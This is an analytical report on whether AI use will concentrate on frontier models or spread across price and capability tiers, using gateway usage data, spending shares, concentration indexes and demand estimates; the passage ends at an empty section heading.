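# Will deployed AI capability concentrate at the frontier or settle into tiers?

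## What is being forecast, and which measures can answer it

Deployed AI capability is the capability of the AI systems people actually use, weighted by how much they use them. It can differ a good deal from the capability of the best system, because a laboratory may keep its strongest model to itself, and customers who could buy the strongest public model often buy a cheaper one. At the end of 2026, those customers choose among hundreds of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The forecasting question is whether use will concentrate in the coming years on a few systems at the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at the time, or settle into tiers. Tiers are lasting groups of models of similar capability and price, which people buy for similar kinds of work.

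### The two positions

Forecasters who expect concentration start from what buyers want. In a post on startup costs, quoted in Birchtree's *The cost to run LLM-powered apps is getting out of hand*, Ethan Ding argues that demand exists only for "the best language model" and that tenfold price cuts come only to models customers have stopped wanting. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models, and found that use of each new model jumped and then steadied within weeks. This shows that switching is easy, but it is only weak evidence that everyone switches to more capable models, because one of the three was a cheap, fast model that did not match the best on benchmarks.

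A better argument for concentration is based on the nature of the work. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, and some rewards depend on rank. A litigant whose opponent has a stronger model wants a stronger one too, however good the old one was. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones, notes that even a minute lead can win the whole prize in a winner-takes-all contest. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Benedict Evans describes the extreme form of concentration as "two or three giant minds that run half of everything".

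However, most work has a level of quality beyond which more is of little use. For example, chess engines can keep improving, but as Fogelson and colleagues observe, a budget smartphone already beats world champions, and someone who only wants to beat a human has no reason to pay for more. Evans points out that some uses of language models have also reached that stage, and run well on a small, old model on the user's own phone. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, says that businesses now set defaults that steer employees away from frontier models and towards mid-priced ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. If most organisations buy this way, cheaper tiers will last as long as there is routine work to do.

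### Terms, and where to draw the frontier

Model use is measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text, each about three quarters of a word by the rule of thumb in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Sellers of inference charge by the million tokens, usually at a higher rate for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the median ratio between the two rates at three in data on the OpenRouter market. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and controls who may serve it.

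A frontier model is one whose measured capability is at or near the highest available at a given date. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the word in much the same sense, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise sets no threshold of computing power, so its boundary moves as technology does. California's Senate Bill 53 instead counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. A fixed number suits a statute because a company can tell whether the law applies to it, but it would distort a forecast. As computing gets cheaper, mid-priced models may also cross the line, and frontier models would then dominate the market only because of how they were defined.

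A forecast also needs a rule for what counts as "near" the frontier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that in the first month of Anthropic's Fable 5, then the strongest model on sale, that model made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while OpenAI's flagship, Sol, made up 25% of those bought from OpenAI. Counting only each company's top model, the frontier's share of the two companies' combined tokens was between 6% and 25%. A month or so later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* also counted Anthropic's Opus series as frontier and reported a share of 45% of tokens. Some of the difference comes from growth and some from a different denominator, but much of it must come from Ramp's broader definition of the frontier. A forecaster should set the rule in advance, for instance by counting every model within a stated distance of the top score on a named index on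 the day of measurement.

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Demirer and colleagues use one from the firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. They warn that a rise from 20 to 21 may represent a different gain in usefulness than a rise from 60 to 61. In December 2025, the token at the 90th percentile of their data came from a model scoring about 0.6, when the best available model scored above 0.7. How much that gap matters depends on what the better model would have let a customer do.

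Fogelson and colleagues formalize this point by comparing developers whose training budgets grow exponentially with developers on a fixed budget, who still gain from better chips and algorithms. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) had argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the second group converges on the first. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this holds for any measure with an upper bound, provided that more computing power never lowers the score, because both groups approach the same limit. If a measure has no upper bound, the gap can last forever. Under a mild condition, it does unless the measure grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

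Suppose a frontier model fails on 1% of steps and a cheap one on 2%, and both error rates then fall tenfold. The gap in accuracy per step shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point. But the gap in task length widens. Their formula gives the longest task a model completes half the time, if steps are independent and every step must succeed, as log(0.5) / log(1 − e) steps, where e is the error rate. The frontier model goes from 69 steps to 693 and the cheap one from 34 to 346, so the gap grows from 35 steps to 347. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers choosing between such models. One checks the code every few hours and cares about accuracy between checks, so she has less and less reason to pay for the frontier model. The other wants the model to work unattended for as long as possible, so he always has a reason to pay for it. Whether cheap models have "nearly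 caught up" therefore depends on the job.

Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers agree on which is better, though they differ in what they will pay for quality, and horizontally differentiated when buyers disagree on which is better even at equal prices. Fradkin found signs of both. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens against Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60% on a coding benchmark against Gemini's 73%. This may be partly because Gemini was new and its free version was limited, but many programmers evidently preferred Sonnet for reasons the benchmark did not capture. Tiers consist of vertical differences, while horizontal differences can keep several developers in business at the same level of capability.

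### Concentration among developers and concentration in capability

These are separate quantities, but arguments about AI markets often confuse them. The usual measure of the first is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in percent. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and four equal firms have an HHI of 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the HHI of the inference market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. This is a large change in competition, but it doesn't show whether customers buy strong or weak models, because the HHI doesn't measure capability.

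The HHI for developers doesn't measure whether capability is concentrated at the frontier or spread across tiers. If one developer sold every model, in three grades, the HHI would be 10,000 and capability would be tiered. If four developers shared the market equally and sold only frontier models, the HHI would be 2,500 and capability would be entirely at the frontier. Real developers already sell several grades. The blogger Simon Willison lists Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the supposedly cheap member of its family, at $1.50 per million input tokens, beside Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10. A company that moves its staff from Opus to Haiku stops using a frontier model but is still an Anthropic customer.

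A few suppliers can dominate a type of work whether the models used for it are among the most capable or the least. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, computes an HHI for each category of use on OpenRouter in 2025 and lists programming and translation among those that a few commercial suppliers dominate. In Demirer and colleagues' figures for the end of that year, programming used the most capable models of any category, with an average index score of 0.51, and translation used the least capable, at 0.32.

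Profit is a third question. Evans mainly asks whether developers will have pricing power, and doubts that they will. But even without pricing power, a frontier model could do half the world's work at a thin margin. Evans's comparison with chips shows how loosely technical lead, demand and profit are related. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced manufacturing, yet many buyers are content with older chips, and TSMC earns less than half of what Apple does.

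### Choosing a weight

Because deployed capability is a weighted quantity, somebody has to pick the weight, and each candidate answers a different question.

The number of models on sale measures how much choice buyers have, but it is a poor guide to how much each model is used. Demirer and colleagues counted 651 models from 85 developers on OpenRouter by December 2025, and OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that about 1.8 models a day have been added since then. In Fradkin's data, models took in a mean of 734 million tokens a day but a median of only 27 million, and some took in none.

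User counts measure exposure, meaning how many people or firms would encounter a fault in a given system. But user shares overlap. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp's platform paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI at all, so at least 28% must have paid both. User counts also give the median firm, which spends about $16 per employee per month, the same weight as a firm in the top 1%, where spending is about $10,200.

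Tokens come closest to measuring the volume of work, but the amount of work per token varies. AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, resend earlier instructions and results to the model at each step. In October the average agentic request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average human request. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens there, 54% of spending and 21% of requests, and each figure is a correct measure of their share of the market.

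Spending shows at least a lower bound on what buyers thought the output was worth, and it shows where the money for training the next model comes from. But it changes with prices even when the work stays the same. Roytburg reports that OpenAI has cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, so a customer who kept using Luna exactly as before would spend 80% less on it. Spending also barely captures the use of models that people run on laptops.

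Computing power is the right weight for questions about chips, electricity, or how many copies of a system could run at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce. This gives a ceiling on total use, but dividing it between strong and weak models requires further assumptions.

Use can also be weighted by the consequences of the decisions a system makes or shapes. This is often the most relevant weighting for safety, since a model that adjusts a power grid matters more than one that drafts a million product descriptions. Consequences are also the hardest to observe, and the right way to add them up depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues note that forecasters should look at the worst system in circulation if a single misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, and at the average system if well-behaved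 systems can jointly defend against bad ones. A forecaster can follow tokens and spending from month to month, but has to reason about consequences separately.

### One market, two readings

Suppose customers have 100 tasks that each need the same number of tokens. They send 10 to a frontier model at $10 per task and 90 to a cheap model at $0.25 per task.

| | Frontier model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
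| Tasks | 10 | 90 |
| Price per task | $10.00 | $0.25 |
| Total spending | $100.00 | $22.50 |
| Share of volume | 10% | 90% |
| Share of spending | 82% | 18% |

Someone who believes in tiers can correctly cite the 90% share of volume, and someone who believes in concentration can correctly cite the 82% share of spending. The HHI does not settle the disagreement, because it indicates high concentration by both volume (8,200) and spending (about 7,000), even though a different model leads on each measure.

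The frontier's share of spending differs from its share of volume because of the price ratio, here 40 to 1. If v is the frontier's share of volume and r is the ratio of its price to the cheap model's, its share of spending is vr / (vr + 1 − v). At a volume share of 10%, the frontier has more than half the spending whenever it costs over nine times as much, which in this market means more than $2.25 a task. A price war among frontier models could therefore cut the frontier's share of spending from 82% to under half without any task changing tier. The example also assumes that every task uses the same number of tokens. If the ten frontier tasks were agentic and used 24 times as many tokens each, roughly the ratio on OpenRouter, the frontier would have 73% of tokens with still only 10% of tasks.

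This split occurs in real markets. In late November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, while closed models received nearly three quarters of the spending. This implies that a closed-model token cost about ten times as much on average. The same arithmetic applies to frontier models, although "closed" and "frontier" are different categories.

### The order of the forecast, and its three outcomes

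The forecaster first chooses a measure, a rule for which models count as frontier, and a target date, then uses the usage data to find the starting point. The next step is to estimate how much buyers will pay for a more capable model, how many developers can afford to stay at the frontier, and how long the best models take to become cheap and widely available. The forecaster then corrects for software that can split a single request between expensive and cheap models. Only after these steps does the forecaster combine the results into probabilities and consider what each outcome would mean for safety.

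Those probabilities should cover three outcomes. In a concentrated market, frontier models have more than half of both tokens and spending. In a tiered market, they have less than half of both, and the gap persists as individual models are replaced. In the third outcome, they have more than half of spending but less than half of tokens, as with the 100 tasks. Half is an arbitrary threshold, but it is easy to check. The tiered outcome requires persistence because slow upgrading could otherwise be mistaken for a tier. None of the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February, according to Demirer and colleagues, so a tier lasts only if developers keep releasing new models below the frontier and customers keep choosing them. A forecaster can give very little weight to a fourth possibility, with most of the tokens at the frontier and most of the spending elsewhere,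 because it would require frontier tokens to be cheaper on average than the rest.

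## Measuring which models people use and pay for

To judge which outcome today's market is closest to, a forecaster needs to know how capable each model is and how much people use it. Most public usage figures come from OpenRouter and similar services, called gateways, which count the tokens that pass through them. Capability scores come from benchmarking firms. Combining the two gives a distribution of deployed capability, which shows the share of use that goes to models above or below any given score.

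### Building the distribution

The forecaster starts with each model's tokens for the month, its price, and its score on one version of a capability index. The forecaster then sorts the models from weakest to strongest and adds up their tokens, starting with the weakest. The score at which the running total passes half of all tokens is the capability of the median token, and the score at which it passes 90% is the 90th percentile. Repeating the calculation with spending, which is tokens multiplied by price, gives the capability of the median dollar.

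Here is an invented market of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Index score | Price per million tokens | Tokens (millions) | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10.00 | 6 | $60.00 | 44.8% |
| B | 55 | $3.00 | 16 | $48.00 | 35.9% |
| C | 48 | $0.50 | 34 | $17.00 | 12.7% |
| D | 35 | $0.20 | 32 | $6.40 | 4.8% |
| E | none | $0.20 | 12 | $2.40 | 1.8% |

With E excluded because it has no score, the median token comes from C and the 90th-percentile token from B. The median dollar goes to B and the 90th-percentile dollar to A. If only A counts as frontier, the frontier has 6% of tokens and 45% of spending, less than half of each. If every model within five points of the best counts, the frontier also includes B, and its shares rise to 22% and 81%. The same month of data then fits the mixed outcome instead of the tiered one.

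Every real dataset contains unscored models like Model E. If E is the weakest model, the percentiles don't change. If it is the strongest, the 90th-percentile token comes from E, and its capability is unknown. Whenever unscored models account for more than a tenth of tokens, the 90th percentile depends on an assumption about them.

### What the 2025 data showed

Demirer and colleagues built such a distribution for 2025. They collected daily token counts and prices from OpenRouter's public pages and the Internet Archive's copies of them, then matched the models to Artificial Analysis's index. Only 48.9% of the models had a score, but those models accounted for 87.2% of tokens. The unscored models accounted for the other 12.8%, enough to matter in principle, but they are probably weak or obscure because benchmarking firms rarely overlook a leading model. If all of them were weaker than the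 scored models, the 90th percentile of all tokens would be about the 88.5th percentile of scored tokens, a trivial change.

The median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, so customers were upgrading quickly. But the 90th-percentile token came from a model that scored about 0.6, which was below the best available, so fewer than one token in ten came from the top of the range. Demirer and colleagues infer that frontier models' extra capability does not justify their price for many uses. They found the same pattern in a second dataset, from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers probably include more large, established companies than OpenRouter's.

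The average differed widely between kinds of work. It was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices varied far more. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The legal figure suggests that the stakes of a task are not a reliable guide to which model people use. However, it may reflect a handful of customers, since nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens went to programming and most other categories were small.

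Demirer and colleagues also estimated how openness affects price. They regressed the logarithm of 152 models' input prices on the index score, whether the model was open-weight, and other features such as its age and developer. The coefficient on openness was −2.00, so an open-weight model cost 1 − e^−2, or about 87%, less than a closed model with the same score. Other versions of the regression gave discounts of between 85% and 91%, and the paper's abstract rounds the figure to 90%. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the gap exists because the index misses something that customers value or because customers distrust open-weight models for reasons such as privacy and support.

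A discount that large makes price a poor stand-in for capability. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, sorted about six weeks of OpenRouter token volume by price and found that models costing under $1 per million input tokens handled roughly 80% of it, while models costing $5 or more handled 3.3%. The method is quick and needs no index, but it would group a strong open-weight model with a weak closed one if their prices were similar.

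Concentration among developers was higher within each use than across the whole marketplace, because different developers led in different kinds of work. In translation the HHI was nearly 8,000. A market with only two developers would have that HHI if one held about 89% of it. Programming, health and marketing had HHIs between 3,000 and 5,000, still much higher than the figure for all uses together.

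In the Azure data, the share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several models still put over 90% of their usage through one, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation. This suggests that the market contains a mix of strong and weak models mainly because different firms choose different models, and only to a small extent because individual firms divide their work among several.

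The Azure data behind that conclusion end in June 2025 and give a small firm the same weight as a large one. Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs its own gateway, found a different pattern among heavy users in May 2026. According to Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume*, a repost of Vercel's report, most applications in the lowest-volume group ran a single model, while most of those with over a million requests ran eleven or more. The typical firm may well stick to one model even if most tokens come from firms that use several.

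### The gateways in 2026

Vercel publishes a monthly index of the traffic through its gateway. The issue with data for July 2026, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), gives Anthropic 65.1% of spending on 29.8% of tokens. Those two shares are enough to work out how much more Anthropic's tokens cost. Dividing a company's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its average price relative to the whole market's average:

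- Anthropic: 65.1 / 29.8 = 2.18
- All other developers: 34.9 / 70.2 = 0.50
- Price gap: 2.18 / 0.50 = 4.4

So the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from everyone else. Unlike the regression on OpenRouter prices, this comparison does not hold capability constant. Part of the gap comes from which models each company chooses to sell. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while V4 Flash, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, cost a sixteenth of that average.

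The same calculation works for open-weight models, for which more months of data are available. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last row is for OpenRouter.

| Period (2026) | Source | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price ÷ open-weight price |
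|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Vercel | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | Vaughan-Nichols | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| Late November | OpenRouter | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 |

The two gateways have different customers, so the last row does not continue the first three. But the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens kept rising after August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put it above 70% in October. On both gateways, open-weight models now account for most of the tokens, while closed models account for most of the spending. The price ratio shows no clear trend. It fell in July because customers took up two newer open-weight models, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GLM 5.2 from Z.ai. These cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so open-weight models no longer form a single tier.

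Closed models are not all frontier models, either. Vercel publishes spending mainly by laboratory, and the four largest frontier laboratories received 89% of it in July. That figure includes their cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, which accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added that month. Two frontier models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, had the largest shares of spending. Fable 5 ranked second with 13.2%, so together they had at least 26%. If all frontier models came from these four laboratories, the frontier models' share of spending was between 26% and 89%. A forecaster needs figures for individual models to narrow that range.

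Open-weight models could also count as near the frontier, depending on the rule used. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of Mozilla's report on open-source AI, lists the open-weight model Kimi K3 at 57 on Artificial Analysis's index and the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 61. Kimi K3 would therefore count as a frontier model if the rule included models within five points of the leader, but not if the margin were three points.

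Average prices need similar care, because they can fall even when no seller has cut a price. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs $1, and the expensive model's share of tokens falls from 20% to 10%. The average price falls from $2.80 to $1.90. Essentially the same thing happened on Vercel's gateway in July, when the average price per token fell by 13.6% but would have stayed about the same with June's mix of models.

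That average combines customers who moved in opposite directions. About a quarter of the teams with substantial use in both months cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and they had typically been paying well above the average. Another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, and had typically been paying below the average. The median team's cost fell by only 2.9%. This looks more like customers working out which model suits them than a general move to cheaper models. Such sorting could end in lasting tiers, or it could continue as new models arrive.

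### Use outside the gateways

Gateways handle a small part of all use. Demirer and colleagues cite 100 trillion tokens for Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry in the second quarter of 2025, while OpenRouter processed 127 trillion in the twelve months to November 2025. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a set of notes on a technology talk show, puts OpenRouter at 1–2% of the world's token volume in February 2026, with customers who lean towards open-weight models. That estimate is rough, and OpenRouter's share may be higher now because it has since grown to 250 trillion tokens in a single week of November.

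Many companies buy AI directly from a laboratory. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports, from Ramp's spending data, that only 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI in July paid a platform that serves many models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' purchases. OpenRouter's open-weight share is therefore a very poor estimate of the open-weight share among American businesses.

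Together, the OpenRouter and Ramp data are fairly good evidence that most tokens in business use do not go to frontier models, as long as only closed models count as frontier. Even if every closed-model token on OpenRouter in late November counted as frontier, the frontier's share there would be 22%. Under Ramp's broader count of frontier models, their share was 45%. Because both shares are below half, the combined share must be too, however the two markets are weighted. It would be about 44.5% if gateways carried 2% of the combined tokens, and about 38% if they carried 30%. The evidence is weaker for the largest companies, whose privately negotiated contracts may not appear in either source.

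Consumer chat products are a larger gap in the data. Demirer and colleagues deliberately exclude applications such as ChatGPT and study only the programming interfaces that businesses use to connect their software to models. A chat subscription has no price per token, and the provider often decides which model answers. Surveys can establish how many people use each service, but respondents may not know which model they used.

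To estimate deployed capability from a survey, a forecaster has to multiply the number of users by tokens per user for each model a service runs. For example, a service might have 95 free users who each use 1,000 tokens a day on a small model, and 5 subscribers who each use 20,000 on a frontier model. The subscribers are 5% of users, but the frontier model processes 51% of the tokens (100,000 of 195,000). Only the company knows how much each group uses, so an outsider should try several values and report the range.

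Gateways do record traffic from consumer applications built by companies other than the AI laboratories. In June 2026 these applications made up 43% of tokens and 26% of spending on Vercel's gateway, while business applications made up 46% of tokens and 60% of spending. Business applications therefore cost about 2.2 times as much per token. If the big chat services resemble these consumer applications, including them would lower the frontier's share of the total. But the comparison is loose, because a laboratory that runs its own chat service pays the cost of computing, not the list price.

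Gateways don't record the use of models that people run on their own machines. Download counts are public, but a download may lead to years of use or to none. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the years before gateway data existed, when downloads and experiments proved developers' interest but gave little evidence of use in working products. Local models tend to be small because they have to fit on the hardware, so leaving them out overstates the capability of the models people use. Leaving out direct contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI understates it. Nobody has measured either error well enough to say whether they cancel out.

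### Who publishes the figures

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell access to models. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits. It worked with the venture capital firm a16z on an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens, announced in OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025). Vercel sells its gateway. The data company Databricks, which publishes an index based on thousands of enterprises, sells both a gateway and software that picks a model for each task. All of these companies gain if customers believe they need many models. Demirer and colleagues are closer to independent, although two of the four worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

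Vercel concludes from its July data that Anthropic's premium reflects the gap between what cheap models can do and what customers need. Shares of tokens and spending alone can't show that, because habit, security rules or a preference for one model's style could produce the same shares. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending. Customers may have sent their harder problems to Anthropic, or the two companies may have had different customers. Testing these explanations would require comparing the tasks that the same customer sends to each company.

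Publishers also define open-weight share differently. Vercel counts only four laboratories that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so its shares are probably too low. Databricks also counts open-weight models from Google and OpenAI, but only includes models that it hosts itself. Figures can differ even for a single marketplace. Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens at 25% by December 2025, while OpenRouter's own figure for the first week of that month is 31%. A forecaster should therefore not read much into a difference of five or six points between sources.

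### Where the readings go wrong

AI agents resend text at each step. A gateway counts all of this text in its token totals, although the provider has usually stored it and charges much less for it. On OpenRouter, the average output token costs 28 times as much as the average stored input token. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. In early January 2026, agents' tokens cost more on average than those of human users, at $1.00 per million against $0.82. By the week of November 9, they cost $0.12 against $0.41. Token shares in late 2026 therefore give great weight to cheap, resent input, and they overstate the share of finished work done by models that are popular for long agentic jobs.

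Counting requests instead of tokens gives yet another picture. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens went to models that had not been there six months earlier. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models in Vercel's data had a half-life of six weeks. But Datadog, a software-monitoring company, reports in *State of AI Engineering* (2026) that GPT-4o was the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, almost two years after OpenAI released it. The two companies have different customers, and many small, routine requests can go to an old model while adding little to token totals. Finding a lasting lower tier therefore requires checking both measures.

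Spending figures are often calculated from list prices. Vercel values every request at the laboratory's published price, and Databricks notes that its spending shares do not represent what it bills. Large customers may negotiate discounts, and some tokens are free. When xAI launched its Grok Code Fast 1 model in August 2025, it subsidised the price heavily, and users of the coding application Roo Code paid nothing for it. The model accounted for a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week.

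The finding that Anthropic took most of the money on that gateway is fairly safe. Its 65.1% share of July spending would fall to half only if its customers paid 46% less than the list price while everyone else's paid in full. The exact size of the price gap is less reliable, because a 20% discount from Anthropic alone would reduce it from 4.4 times to 3.5 times.

Capability indexes become less reliable as models approach the top of their scales. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing the tests built to measure it and that the gap between the top models is shrinking. As scores bunch together, a rule such as "within five points of the best" counts more models as frontier, so the frontier's share of use rises even if no one switches models. Index makers then replace old tests with harder ones, which can lower scores. The best model of December 2025 scored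 above 0.7, or 70 points, on Artificial Analysis's index, while the later leader in NeuronFeed's summary scored 61. Models did not get worse in between, so the scale must have changed, and joining the two series would show a false decline. Comparing the two dates requires rescoring the old models on the new version.

A single month is also a poor guide to the direction of the market. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway rose by almost 20% in May 2026, stayed level in June and fell by 13.6% in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2% in August. Google's share of tokens dropped from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. The June figures were unusual because a US export-control order took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, and it did not return until July 1. Daily figures vary even more.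 Constellation Research cites a record open-weight share of 62% for August 22, compared with 56% for the whole month.

A trend that lasts several months can still reverse. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August. Extending that rise in a straight line would have given 56% by December, but by then the share had fallen back to 25%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to the success of closed models from xAI, including the cheap and popular Grok Code Fast 1. The rise in 2026 is better evidence of a lasting change because it has lasted longer, gone much further and appeared on two gateways at once, but a similar closed model could still reverse it.

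## Estimating how much buyers pay for a more capable model

Usage figures show what customers bought given the prices and capabilities at the time. A forecaster also needs to know what they would buy if the best models' lead grew or the price gap narrowed. That depends on how much a model's share rises with its capability and falls with its price. From these two effects, the forecaster can calculate how much more a better model can cost before a weaker one matches its sales.

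### Why buyers spread out, and why they might crowd at the top

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) explains how buyers sort themselves across a range of products ranked by quality. Each buyer moves up the range until the next unit of quality costs more than it is worth to them. Those who value quality most choose the top products and the rest choose lower ones, without the seller having to know how much each buyer values quality.

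Suppose a product costs half the square of its quality to make, so quality 3 costs $4.50 and quality 4 costs $8. One buyer values each unit of quality at $3 and another at $4. If competition keeps prices at cost, the first buys quality 3 for $4.50 and the second buys quality 4 for $8. A monopolist who cannot tell the two apart earns the most by selling quality 2 for $6 and quality 4 for $14. It makes the cheaper version worse than the one sold under competition because the second buyer would switch to a better one. Both markets have two tiers, but the gap in quality is wider under monopoly.

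This result depends on frontier models costing more per token to serve than weaker ones. If they didn't, competition would push both to the same price and everyone would choose the better model, so tiers based on quality would not last.

In Rosen's 1981 model of superstars, demand concentrates on the best performers because small differences in talent bring large differences in sales. This happens when one performer can serve a huge audience and two mediocre performances don't make up for one good one. Language models fit fairly well, since a developer can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for. The argument weakens if the best model is much more expensive to run, because customers then weigh a small gain in quality against a large difference in price.

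Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, builds on Rosen's work. He named his theory after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. As in Fogelson and colleagues' example of task length, a mistake at any step can ruin the whole job. An AI model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the completion rate rises to 90%, so a buyer might reasonably pay far more for the more reliable model.

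Kremer also shows that the most skilled workers end up working with each other. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the customer's own staff and software handle nine while a model handles the tenth. If each of the nine succeeds 99% of the time, raising the model's success rate from 90% to 99% adds 8.2 percentage points to the chance of finishing the job. If each succeeds only 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 3.5 points. Customers who are already reliable therefore gain the most from the best model.

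The O-ring arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them before the end. If a test caught every mistake and the model could try again once, with the same chance of success, the 99% model would get each step right 99.99% of the time. It would complete 100 steps 99% of the time while doing only about 1% more work, beating the 99.9% model working without checks. In a version of Kremer's model where workers spot defects between stages, the best workers go to the late stages, where a mistake destroys more finished work. The case for paying a large premium is thus strongest for long jobs that are hard to check along the way.

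### An estimate from weekly sales

All of these mechanisms are plausible, so the size of the premium has to be estimated from data. The most detailed estimate is in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly using archived copies of its web pages, and matched them to prices and benchmark results. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. Each version is a fixed set of trained parameters, so its capability doesn't change after release.

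Artificial Analysis rescaled its capability index several times over this period, so Zhang and colleagues built their own scale from its benchmark results, with a statistical method examiners use to compare people who took different tests. One unit is one standard deviation of capability among the models offered at a positive price. The best available model improved by about 1.03 units a year, so one unit is roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

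They then estimated a logit equation, a standard way of modelling how people choose among competing products:

ln(sᵢ / s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + other terms

Here sᵢ is version i's share of tokens, kᵢ is its capability and pᵢ is its price. s₀ is the share of everything outside the paid, benchmarked versions, such as free models and obscure ones. The other terms control for speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model, whether it is open-weight, its developer, and the week. Because the equation controls for the developer, the capability coefficient θ comes mainly from comparing stronger and weaker versions from the same company.

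The main estimates are 2.74 for θ and 0.69 for the price coefficient λ, from 11,004 weekly observations of 261 versions up to May 2026. Since e^2.74 is about 15, a version that is one standard deviation more capable than another at the same price should have about 15 times its share. The 95% confidence interval for θ is about 2.0 to 3.5, or between 7 and 32 times the share.

A version's own share can't always grow fifteenfold, because shares must add up to 100%. If a version improved by one standard deviation and nothing else changed, the equation implies that its share would rise from 1% to 13.5%, or from 10% to 63%. A λ of 0.69 means that doubling a version's price cuts its sales relative to everything else by 38%.

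The capability coefficient was fairly robust when Zhang and colleagues changed the method. It rose to 2.88 when they let each developer's popularity vary by quarter. It fell to 2.48 when they measured capability only with knowledge tests, and to 2.00 when they used only agentic tests. Even a coefficient of 2.00 implies a sevenfold difference in share.

### Differences between kinds of work

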